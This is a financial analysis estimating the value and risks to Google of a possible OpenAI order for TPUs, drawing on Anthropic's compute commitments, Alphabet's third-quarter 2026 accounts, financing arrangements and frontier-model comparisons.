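Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the Google Cloud figure rose in the amended filing of 2 November. If the other two figures still hold, the leases and the cloud minimum come to $282.5 billion, and adding the estimate brings the total to between $407.5 billion and $432.5 billion.

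The cloud minimum is the firmest part. Anthropic has to pay it however much capacity it uses, and can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). But Anthropic doesn't state how much of the money is for TPUs. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes the contract as a hosting deal, so some of the money may pay for space, electricity and services.

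The estimate for 2028 to 2031 is much less certain. Anthropic has agreed to buy the capacity, but Zinner explains that the cost depends on prices, how much suppliers deliver and how Anthropic deploys the capacity. Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its table of commitments. The estimate also covers suppliers other than Google.

The $400 billion is a rough estimate of what Anthropic may pay several companies for TPUs and related services over about seven years. Google's guaranteed share is $121.3 billion, or about $16.5 billion a year by Sean's calculation. An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years, but Zinner could not tell whether the two figures cover the same agreements.

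Parekh also calculates that TPUs make up about half of Anthropic's compute commitments, which he puts at close to $800 billion. Anthropic has since raised its total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That total apparently excludes the later estimate, so it should be compared with the $282.5 billion, which is about 31% of it. This share is approximate because the filing's measures overlap, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

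Anthropic's orders are also easy to double-count in gigawatts. In a funding statement published by the Singaporean investor GIC, Anthropic announced 5 gigawatts of "next-generation TPU capacity" with Google and Broadcom. Broadcom describes its own 3.5 gigawatts as "part of the multiple gigawatts" Anthropic has committed to, in a filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. The 5 gigawatts therefore probably include the 3.5. With the gigawatt due in 2026, Anthropic's orders would total about 6 gigawatts, rather than the 9.5 reached by adding all three figures.

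Meta is the other large buyer, but much less is known about its orders. SemiAnalysis reported in August that Google had promised to rent TPUs to Meta, and in early December the company was close to leasing 375 megawatts from Crux AI. At the price Crux seems to be paying Google, the chips for that lease would cost about $12.6 billion.

### Who receives the money

Customers pay Google to rent TPUs through its cloud or to buy them outright. Google then has to cover the costs of its design partner, the memory manufacturers and TSMC.

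By contrast, an Anthropic subsidiary leases the equipment from Broadcom and owes Broadcom a fee every quarter, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Google presumably earns something for its design and software, but the amount is unknown, and Anthropic blacked out the price per chip pod in the contracts it published.

Broadcom will also accept up to $42 billion of this rent, about a quarter of the $161.2 billion, as IOUs that can convert into Anthropic shares. These notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. Anthropic didn't expect to issue any before its listing, according to Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*.

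According to Hutcheson, outside investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom backs $30 billion of that debt, which suggests it earns a good deal from the hardware.

| Arrangement | Whom the AI company pays | Who is most exposed if it stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud contract | Google | Google |
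| Outright purchase from Google | Google | Google, for unpaid deliveries and lost future orders |
| Broadcom lease | Broadcom | Broadcom |
| Lease from AI XPV | AI XPV | Its lenders and Broadcom |

OpenAI could use any of these arrangements. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone call the AI XPV loan the first in a programme for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. They name OpenAI and Anthropic among the programme's intended users. But Broadcom also helps make OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, so they may have meant that chip rather than TPUs.

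The revenue Google would record from an order depends heavily on whether Google or Broadcom is the seller. If Google sold OpenAI $34 billion of TPU systems directly, it would probably record the full amount and deduct its costs. If Broadcom were the seller, Google might record only its fee. Broadcom has agreed to design and supply future TPUs through 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*, so it would probably profit either way. MediaTek might take some of Broadcom's business if OpenAI mainly wanted the 8i inference chip.

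### What a one-gigawatt order would be worth

One gigawatt is a convenient unit for valuing an order of unknown size. Three published deals give some idea of the price:

| Deal | Amount | Capacity | Amount per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crux AI's contract with Google | $16.8 billion | 0.5 GW, if it covers exactly the 2027 capacity | $34 billion |
| AI XPV's loan | $34.5 billion | More than 1 GW | Under $34.5 billion, plus any money its owners put in |
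| Anthropic's leases through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | 3.5 to 4.5 GW | $36 billion to $46 billion |

The capacity in the last row is uncertain because Anthropic's lease total may cover more than Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts. Dina, citing a Reuters report from before the public filing, puts the TPU lease at $125.2 billion, $36 billion less than the later figure. AI XPV's loan is close to that $36 billion difference, so the later figure may also include AI XPV's systems. If so, the leases cover about 4.5 gigawatts and cost $36 billion per gigawatt.

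Lease payments should be higher than a purchase price because they also cover interest and the owner's profit. The best single estimate is that OpenAI would pay about $34 billion per gigawatt to buy the systems. A reasonable range is $27 billion to $46 billion. The low end assumes that OpenAI negotiates 20% off Crux's price. The 20% is an invented figure, meant to reflect OpenAI's bargaining power and the cost of adapting its software. The high end assumes that OpenAI leases the systems on Anthropic's terms, interpreted in the most expensive way.

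The estimate rests on several other assumptions:

- The price per gigawatt in 2027 is about the same as in these deals, even if OpenAI gets newer chips.
- All the deals measure power in the same way. If OpenAI's gigawatt included cooling and other overheads, and these added 20% to the power the chips use, the order would contain only 0.83 gigawatts of chips and cost about $28 billion.
- OpenAI pays separately for electricity and buildings. Hutcheson's figures for five data centres intended for Anthropic come to $10.6 billion of construction debt per gigawatt, none of which pays for chips.

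Uncertainty about the order's size affects its value far more than uncertainty about the price. At $34 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt trial would cost $3.4 billion, and a 3-gigawatt commitment would cost about $100 billion.

### Comparison with Anthropic and Nvidia

A gigawatt for OpenAI would be about a sixth of what Anthropic has ordered. Anthropic's leases average $32 billion a year over five years, and its cloud minimum adds $16.5 billion a year, so $34 billion equals about eight months of those payments. The order would make OpenAI an important TPU customer, but a much smaller one than Anthropic.

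The same order would make less difference to Nvidia, which reported $51.2 billion of data-centre revenue for the three months to October 2025. The $34 billion would be two thirds of that quarter's revenue, or about a sixth of a year's at that rate. Nvidia's sales have grown since, so both shares would now be smaller. OpenAI's existing and planned Nvidia capacity is about 12 times the size of a one-gigawatt TPU order.

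Nvidia has publicly played down the threat from TPUs. In November 2025, after Nvidia's share price fell on reports that Meta might buy TPUs, the company posted that it was delighted by Google's success and still supplied Google. It also said its technology was a generation ahead of the industry and the only platform that ran every AI model. The claim about running every model may be true in practice for many buyers, but it would be less persuasive if OpenAI's models ran well on TPUs.

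Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio site suggests that it takes the competition more seriously than it let on in its post. Dina points out that Broadcom's support for Anthropic is similar. An AI developer choosing between GPUs and TPUs may therefore now be comparing financing offers as well as chips.

### Forecasts of TPU sales

Parekh's chart includes a forecast that TPU sales will reach $138 billion in 2028, but he attributes it only to "one analyst" and doesn't give its date or method. It is unclear whether the figure includes rentals through Google's cloud or the money that goes to Broadcom, so it's weak evidence of what Google itself will earn.

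At $34 billion per gigawatt, the $138 billion forecast implies sales of about 4 gigawatts of TPU systems in a single year. Anthropic alone is unlikely to account for all of that, because its 5 gigawatts of next-generation capacity begin to arrive in 2027 and will probably take several years to deliver. To reach the forecast, Google would need several more very large orders, perhaps from Meta, Oracle or OpenAI.

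An OpenAI order of one gigawatt would be worth about a quarter of the $138 billion if Google delivered it all in 2028. But adding the order to the forecast could count it twice, because Parekh's chart lists OpenAI among the customers.

Broadcom itself expects AI chip revenue of about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028, according to Dina. It can see its customers' orders, but it also has an interest in encouraging investors. The totals include other chips, such as Jalapeño, and presumably TPUs that Google will keep. They suggest that TPU production will grow quickly, but they don't show how many TPUs Google will sell.

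### What OpenAI's custom would prove

An OpenAI order would be better evidence of the quality of TPUs than another order from Anthropic. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and agreed to provide much more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions. Other buyers could suspect that Anthropic uses TPUs partly because Google helps finance it. OpenAI has no known arrangement like this with Google, and Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI. If OpenAI still bought TPUs in large numbers, it would presumably have decided that they were worth the trouble of moving its models.

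Other buyers would need to know more before drawing that conclusion for themselves. OpenAI might get a discount that they can't get, or buy mainly to put pressure on Nvidia. It can also afford to hire specialists to rewrite its software. A bank that wants to run an ordinary PyTorch model would learn little from OpenAI's success, except perhaps that Google's tools had improved. A second order, placed after OpenAI had used the first chips for a year, would be much more convincing than the announcement of the first.

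Lenders might benefit more directly. They treat the TPU racks as collateral, so they care who else could use the racks if Anthropic stopped paying. Few companies could, but if OpenAI had adapted its models to TPUs, it could take over some of them, and lenders could expect to recover more of their money.

A wider market for used TPUs could make future TPU deals cheaper to finance. Hutcheson reports that AI XPV pays 5.75% on its largest block of debt, which Broadcom backs, and 8.5% on the riskiest block, which Broadcom doesn't back. If the wider market lowered the average rate on a similar $34.5 billion loan by one percentage point, the borrower would save up to $345 million a year. The effect would be weaker if Anthropic and OpenAI ran into trouble at the same time, since neither would then want the other's chips.

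### Dependence on a few AI developers

An OpenAI order would make Google's chip business less dependent on Anthropic but not on AI developers in general. Among outside orders whose size is public, Anthropic has about 6 gigawatts, or 92%, and Crux has the other 0.5. Adding a gigawatt for OpenAI would reduce Anthropic's share to 80%, but the two AI developers together would have 93%. The true shares are lower because these figures exclude Oracle's TPUs and those that Meta and other customers rent from Google.

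Selling chips to OpenAI as well as Anthropic would protect Google if Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI, because Google could sell fewer chips to Anthropic and more to OpenAI. It would help less if businesses decided they were paying too much for AI, since both developers would then need less computing. Demand from trading firms would give Google more protection against that, though probably on a much smaller scale.

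Anthropic can afford its payments for now. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sean, and EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months. Later payments look harder to afford. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the commitments before the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months, or 1.7 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

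Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, so it could reach that level fairly soon, although it has costs other than compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned its computing around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of what might happen. But the commitments are much larger now, and nobody outside Anthropic can check how cautious the current forecast is.

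If Anthropic had to cut back, other suppliers might lose business before Google. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are cancellable or subject to conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Zinner describes a contract with SpaceXAI, for up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity, that either side can end on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Anthropic could leave the SpaceXAI contract much more easily than its contract with Google.

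Broadcom is more exposed to Anthropic than Google is. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's average yearly commitment equals 39% of Broadcom's revenue but about 4% of Alphabet's. If Anthropic failed, though, Google could lose money on its Anthropic shares and on the data-centre rent it has promised to help cover, as well as on the cloud contract.

Google's exposure to OpenAI would depend on the terms of the deal. If OpenAI paid in full on delivery, Google would keep the money whatever happened to OpenAI later, but repossessed or unwanted TPUs from either developer could still be resold at low prices and compete with Google's new ones. If Google let OpenAI pay over several years, or guaranteed OpenAI's rent as Nvidia has done, Google would also bear some of the risk that OpenAI couldn't meet its other commitments.

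## What would the deal do to Google's cloud revenue, profit and cash?

A one-gigawatt order from OpenAI, at about $34 billion, would exceed Google Cloud's total revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which was $30.7 billion. That revenue grew 103%, up from the 82% growth Pichai reported for the second quarter. Alphabet as a whole still spent more cash than it took in, and its shares fell sharply the day after it reported the results.

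### Alphabet's third quarter

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | $15.2 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Cloud operating income | $3.6 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Cash from operations | $48.4 billion | $42.3 billion |
| Capital spending | $24.0 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | $24.5 billion | −$9.1 billion |

*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) cites Alphabet's release, in which operations brought in $42,290 million and capital spending took $51,355 million, leaving free cash flow of minus $9,065 million. Free cash flow had also been negative in the second quarter. Alphabet covered the gap by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares.

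Alphabet's shares closed 12.64% lower on 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Cloud was not the reason, and the fund manager David Wagner thought Google Cloud had done what it was supposed to. "The problem is everything else," he said in Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). Search revenue grew by 12%, compared with 17% in the previous quarter and the 15% analysts had expected.

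Alphabet's earnings would have missed forecasts even without the $8.7 billion paper loss that another analyst, Luke Lango, traced to its stake in SpaceX. Lango called the loss "accounting noise" and argued that it was why investors were selling. The loss cut earnings by 55 cents a share, to $2.12. Without it, they would have been $2.67, still below the $3.02 analysts had expected, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*. Operating income, which excludes such losses, was $40.6 billion, also below the forecast of $43.2 billion.

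Free cash flow also disappointed, partly because of the TPU business. Wheatley reports that analysts had expected $2.7 billion even with capital spending of $55.1 billion. Those forecasts imply about $57.8 billion of cash from operations, $15.5 billion more than Alphabet got. Its inventory grew by $3.2 billion during the quarter, probably because of TPU parts, and it paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Commission. Without those two items, free cash flow would have been about minus $0.6 billion. TPU inventory therefore explains perhaps a fifth of the shortfall in cash from operations and none of the slowdown in search. None of the analysts Gerut quotes mentioned the OpenAI plan, which The Information had reported the day before the results.

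### How much Google earns from TPU sales

Alphabet has called TPU system sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth but hasn't given a figure. Most cloud revenue still comes from Google Cloud Platform, which rents out computing, storage and software. Haranas reports that Kurian described growth without the hardware sales as "very, very strong". Platform revenue presumably includes what customers pay to rent TPUs in Google's own data centres, so TPUs bring in more for Google Cloud than the hardware sales alone.

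An outside forecast gives a rough idea of the missing number. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quotes an August 2026 report by Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak. He expected Google to sell only 0.3 gigawatts of hardware in the second half of 2026, then 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028. He forecast revenue of $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, or about $26 billion per gigawatt.

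If Google delivered half of the 0.3 gigawatts in the third quarter, it sold about $4 billion of hardware. That would be 13% of the quarter's cloud revenue and about a quarter of its growth from a year earlier, which fits both Alphabet's wording and Kurian's. Without those sales, cloud revenue would still have grown by about 76%.

Alphabet itself expects sales to be much larger in 2027, when it will deliver most of what customers have ordered. Nowak's $84 billion would equal two thirds of Google Cloud's current revenue of about $123 billion a year. For 2028, Nowak's forecast is well below the $138 billion in Parekh's chart, though the two may not count the same things. Nowak's price per gigawatt is also about a quarter lower than what Crux AI seems to be paying. At that price, a gigawatt for OpenAI would bring in about $26 billion instead of $34 billion.

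### How the accounts treat rented and sold TPUs

The same TPU system affects Alphabet's accounts very differently depending on whether Google rents it out or sells it.

To rent out a system, Google first pays for the equipment and records the cost as capital spending. Its cash falls immediately, but its profit doesn't fall yet, because Google now owns an asset. It then deducts part of the cost, called depreciation, from profit in each year of the system's life. The customer pays as it uses the machines, so Google records the revenue over several years.

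To sell a system, Google pays for the parts and holds them as inventory. This spending reduces cash from operations and doesn't count as capital spending. The sale doesn't affect profit until delivery, when Google records the whole price as revenue and the whole cost as an expense. The customer may pay a deposit before delivery, or pay some time after Google sends the bill.

Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending, so paying for the parts lowers it by the same amount in both cases. The cases differ in how soon Google gets the money back.

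The following example uses invented numbers. A system costs Google $70 million. Google can sell it for $100 million, or rent it out for five years at $30 million a year and pay $6 million a year for electricity, space and staff. Depreciation is $14 million a year. All amounts are in millions of dollars:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented: revenue | 0 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
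| Rented: profit | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Rented: cash | −70 | 24 | 24 | 50 |
| Sold: revenue | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Sold: profit | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Sold: cash | −70 | 100 | 0 | 30 |

Renting earns $20 million more than selling, but Google has to wait for the money. If money costs Google 10% a year, a dollar that arrives in a year is worth about 91 cents today, and one that arrives in five years is worth 62 cents. At that rate, renting and selling are worth almost the same today, about $21 million each. Renting is better if Google can borrow at less than 10%, and selling is better if its money costs more than that or if it can earn a higher return by using the cash elsewhere.

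Renting also leaves Google with the risk that the chips go out of date, which a sale would pass to the buyer. If the customer in the example left after three years and nobody else wanted the machines, Google would have collected $72 million after spending $70 million.

A large sale can also make growth look erratic. If OpenAI took a gigawatt in 2027 and nothing afterwards, Google Cloud would need an extra $34 billion from other sources in 2028 to keep its revenue flat.

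### Margins on hardware and on cloud services

Nowak assumed a gross margin of 30% on TPU sales, meaning that 30% of the price is left after the cost of making the product, before research, sales staff and other overheads. On a $34 billion order, gross profit would be about $10 billion, the same as the hypothetical profit per gigawatt in the earlier example of when Google should sell to OpenAI.

OpenAI's bargaining power could shrink that profit sharply. At a 30% margin, the systems in a $34 billion order would cost Google $23.8 billion. If OpenAI got 20% off, it would pay $27.2 billion, and Google's profit would fall by two thirds, from $10.2 billion to $3.4 billion.

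Google doesn't publish its margin on rented TPUs. Google Cloud's operating margin was 36.2% in the third quarter, up from 23.7% a year earlier, but that figure covers databases, office software and security as well as chips. Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the July earnings call, reports that Alphabet's managers said TPU sales would weigh on cloud's gross margin in the short term. They evidently expect those sales to earn less per dollar of revenue than the rest of cloud.

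The deal could raise Google Cloud's profit even as it lowers the margin. At its third-quarter rate, Google Cloud earns about $44 billion a year on $123 billion of revenue. Adding $34 billion of TPU sales and $10 billion of profit from them would reduce the margin to about 35% and raise profit by 23%. This is the best case, because it assumes Google has no extra overheads and gives OpenAI no discount.

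Cloud margins may also fall at about the same time because Alphabet is using more of other companies' computing capacity. Alphabet expects this to put pressure on margins in the fourth quarter, according to 网易. In July its managers described such capacity, including SpaceX's, as an expensive short-term way to serve large customers, according to Statementdog's summary. A weaker margin in early 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that TPU sales were unprofitable.

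#### The cost of training Gemini

Google Cloud's reported margin is also higher than it would be if the division paid for Gemini's development. Google Cloud sells access to Gemini, but in its annual reports Alphabet counts the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", not Google Cloud.

In the third quarter, Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, had operating income of $39.2 billion, and Google Cloud had $11.1 billion. Together they earned $50.3 billion, but Alphabet's total operating income was $40.6 billion, so the rest of the company lost about $9.7 billion. That loss includes model development, corporate costs and ventures such as the robotaxi company Waymo.

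If Google Cloud bore 24% of the $9.7 billion, in proportion to its revenue, its margin would drop from 36% to about 29%. If it bore the full amount, its margin would be below 5%, but that would be unreasonable because Search and the Gemini app use the same models. The 29% estimate is probably more accurate, though it includes some costs unrelated to AI.

This is a good reason not to judge whether AI is profitable by cloud profit. It has little bearing on the OpenAI deal, because Google would train Gemini whether or not OpenAI bought any chips. But it does make TPU sales look less inferior to the cloud business, since Google doesn't need to train a model to sell hardware.

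### Paying for parts before the customer pays

Rijo reports that Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026. Alphabet's release didn't give a reason for the increase, but Kurian said all the TPU stock was for signed contracts, which suggests that TPUs were the main cause. If the whole increase is TPU parts, and those parts cost Google 70% of a selling price of $34 billion per gigawatt, the increase is enough for a little under half a gigawatt.

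An OpenAI order would add to this stock. The parts for a gigawatt would cost about $24 billion, but Google wouldn't have to pay for them all at once. Suppose it delivers the order in four quarterly batches and pays $6 billion for the parts in each batch a quarter before delivery. If OpenAI pays on delivery, Google never has more than $6 billion of its own money tied up. If OpenAI pays a quarter after each delivery, that rises to $12 billion, because Google has to pay for the second batch before OpenAI has paid for the first.

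A profitable order could therefore reduce Alphabet's free cash flow for several quarters before increasing it. A deposit from OpenAI would reduce or prevent that drop. Alphabet's cash flow statement shows that deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for things Alphabet has yet to deliver, rose by $2.6 billion in the third quarter, but some or all of that could have come from ordinary cloud customers.

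Even a successful sale would pay for little of Alphabet's own expansion. The company plans capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and more than $300 billion in 2027. Its operations generated about $180 billion in cash over the 12 months to September. If that stayed the same, free cash flow in 2027 would be around minus $120 billion, though cash from operations will probably grow. A $10 billion profit from OpenAI would cover only about 3% of that year's capital spending.

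Alphabet has been filling the gap by issuing shares and borrowing. It announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion from the shares, according to Gerut, and its long-term debt reached $125.1 billion in September, up from $21.6 billion a year earlier. That gives Alphabet some reason to prefer customers who pay for hardware up front over those who rent it and pay over five years.

### Two figures for the backlog

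A signed contract with OpenAI would show up first in the backlog, well before Google recorded any revenue from it. Press reports give two figures for the backlog at the end of September, and both appear to be right. 网易 gives $561 billion for Google Cloud, while Rijo cites $567.7 billion for Alphabet as a whole, from the quarterly filing. The $6.7 billion difference would then be contracts in other parts of the company.

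The cloud backlog was $514 billion at the end of June, according to IEEE ComSoc, so it grew by about 9% in the third quarter. Comparing the June figure with $567.7 billion would overstate that growth as more than 10%.

Alphabet expects to record just over 55% of the cloud backlog as revenue within 24 months. Even without new customers, that would bring in about $310 billion, or $155 billion a year, which is more than Google Cloud's current annual revenue. A one-gigawatt order from OpenAI would add about 6% to the backlog.

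Some customers may not be able to pay what they have promised, and Anthropic's minimum payments alone probably make up about a fifth of the backlog. Rijo reports that Alphabet itself has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not yet started. Many of those purchases are for Google's own use, but it would generally still owe its suppliers if a big customer defaulted.

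### Can OpenAI pay?

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal. That had hardly changed in two months, although OpenAI said its revenue was "rapidly growing". A $70 billion figure circulated in September, but Axios' sources said it was higher because it counted sales through partners in full.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as shares given to employees, so the full loss was probably larger.

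OpenAI can't buy TPUs out of profit, so it would need money from investors or lenders. A gigawatt of TPUs would cost $34 billion, or about eight months of OpenAI's revenue. Spread over five years, that would be $6.8 billion a year before interest, or about 14% of current annual revenue. A 100-megawatt trial would cost $3.4 billion and be much easier to afford.

These sums would add to what OpenAI already owes. Its existing and planned Nvidia capacity comes to roughly $450 billion, about nine years of its revenue at the current rate. If OpenAI bought cheaper TPUs in place of some of the planned capacity, the order would ease its finances slightly. Google would take a bigger risk if the order came in addition to all of that capacity.

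OpenAI's ability to pay for the TPUs also depends on why its revenue has levelled off, and the published figures fit two explanations. If OpenAI lacks the computing power to serve more customers, TPUs would help it earn the money to pay for the chips, but if customers are going elsewhere, more chips would only add to its losses.

OpenAI could probably pay for one gigawatt as long as investors keep funding it. For an order of several gigawatts, Google would be relying on investors to stay confident in OpenAI for years, so it would be sensible for Google to ask for payment early.

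### Who loses if a buyer fails

If OpenAI ran out of money, Google's loss would depend on when it happened. If that was before delivery, Google would still have the parts or finished systems. It could look for another buyer, as most manufacturers would have to, or use the TPUs in its own data centres if it had the space and power. If chips were scarce at the time, Google might lose almost nothing.

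After delivery, Google could lose money on the order only if it had sold on credit. It would then be one of many creditors trying to recover the money or some used chips. With a rental, Google would still own the machines but would need a new customer. In the invented example, it has recovered only $48 million of its $70 million after two years.

Google also carries risk from deals in which it sells nothing directly. According to Rijo, Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $98.5 billion in guarantees covering data centres and power equipment owned by other companies. Alphabet has promised to pay the bills for these data centres if their tenants don't. This helps developers whose tenants are young AI companies, because banks will lend more readily when Alphabet guarantees the rent.

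A guarantee costs Alphabet no cash unless a tenant fails, so capital spending and free cash flow don't show the risk. The guarantees total nearly as much as Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for the campus in Ohio, and more than half of Alphabet's operating cash flow over the past year.

Alphabet probably wouldn't lose the whole amount. It could rent an abandoned building to someone else or, since it is short of powered space, move its own TPUs in. If tenants behind a fifth of the guarantees failed and Alphabet recovered half of what it paid, it would lose about $10 billion, roughly its profit on a gigawatt of TPUs at full price. But tenants are most likely to fail together, when demand for AI computing falls, and then neither Google nor anyone else would have much use for the buildings.

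Nobody has reported that any of these guarantees concern OpenAI, but OpenAI might ask for one if it wanted to house TPUs in a new building. Hutcheson's figures for Anthropic's data centres suggest construction debt of about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Guaranteeing that much debt for OpenAI would raise Alphabet's total guarantees by about 11%. Google would then be paid for the chips on delivery but would bear the risk of OpenAI defaulting for as long as the guarantee lasted.

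## What would the deal do to Google's position among frontier AI developers?

Even a profitable sale could leave Google worse off if OpenAI used the chips to win customers from Gemini or Search. That risk depends on how closely matched the two companies already are and how much one order would help OpenAI.

### Where Google stands

Google trailed OpenAI and Anthropic for much of 2026 and caught up in the autumn. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. Google's Argon model scored 53 at its launch on 30 September, level with OpenAI's best model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's previous model in a tier above its smaller Flash series had scored 30.

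Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October with 59 points. It had the best score on four of the nine tests then in the index but didn't lead in coding or office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Within three weeks Anthropic and OpenAI had both overtaken it. These scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and its page on *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*:

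| Model | Developer | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |

The two-point gap between Google and OpenAI doesn't mean much. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its tests in late October, Argon went from a tie with GPT-6 Astra to seven points behind it, although neither model had changed.

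Google does better when ordinary users judge. On the website Arena, people vote for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer. *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026) reported that Carbon and Argon shared first place there in the week to 15 November. Claude Fable 5.2 was not yet among the top models in that ranking, and Arena lists new models only after they receive a certain number of votes.

Gemini looks weaker on price. When Artificial Analysis plotted models' scores against their cost per task, only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were on the best-value line, so a customer could match or beat any Gemini model's score elsewhere without paying more. This is surprising for a company that designs its own chips, but Argon used 62,000 output tokens per task at its launch, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Using twice as many tokens can offset much of the benefit customers would get from cheap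 chips.

OpenAI and Google are probably close in consumer use. OpenAI serves around one billion people, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Google's Gemini app reportedly has about a billion users too. But OpenAI usually counts weekly ChatGPT users, while Google counts monthly users, which includes more occasional ones. The totals also don't measure how much each person uses the product.

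In late November, Parekh called the frontier "a two-horse race" between OpenAI and Anthropic. That may be fair for revenue from selling AI models, which Google doesn't publish separately, but the test scores and user numbers don't justify leaving Google out.

### Who has the most compute?

Google owns far more computing power than either rival, but DeepMind gets only part of it. Epoch AI compares developers by converting all their chips into the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same peak speed. One Ironwood TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains. At the end of 2025 the estimates were:

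| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100s | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |

The estimated ranges for OpenAI's and DeepMind's compute overlap so much that either could have had more. Google as a whole owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, with almost 4 million of that in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with systems such as video recommendation, so it probably uses less than half of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

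All of these figures will have grown a lot in 2026. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and some forecasters expected it and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

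Google's supply is growing quickly too. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025, although some of those TPUs will serve Anthropic and other customers.

### How much could one order change?

OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach the "low double digits" of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI illustrates this with 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, which would mean growth of about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, the time OpenAI would otherwise need to add *x* gigawatts is

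**ln(1 + x / 12) / ln(2.5) years**

where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives a rough measure of the head start an order would provide:

| TPUs that add to OpenAI's compute | Increase in its total | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 gigawatts | 0.8% | 3 days |
| 0.25 gigawatts | 2% | 8 days |
| 1 gigawatt | 8% | 1 month |
| 3 gigawatts | 25% | 3 months |

The second row could also describe a one-gigawatt order in which three quarters of the TPUs replaced chips OpenAI would have bought elsewhere.

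The head start would be longer if OpenAI's other plans slipped. If OpenAI had only 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, an extra gigawatt would give it a head start of about two months. It could fall that far short if its revenue stays flat and lenders become more cautious. But OpenAI's 12-gigawatt forecast may already include some TPUs. If so, the order would help OpenAI meet the forecast but not exceed it.

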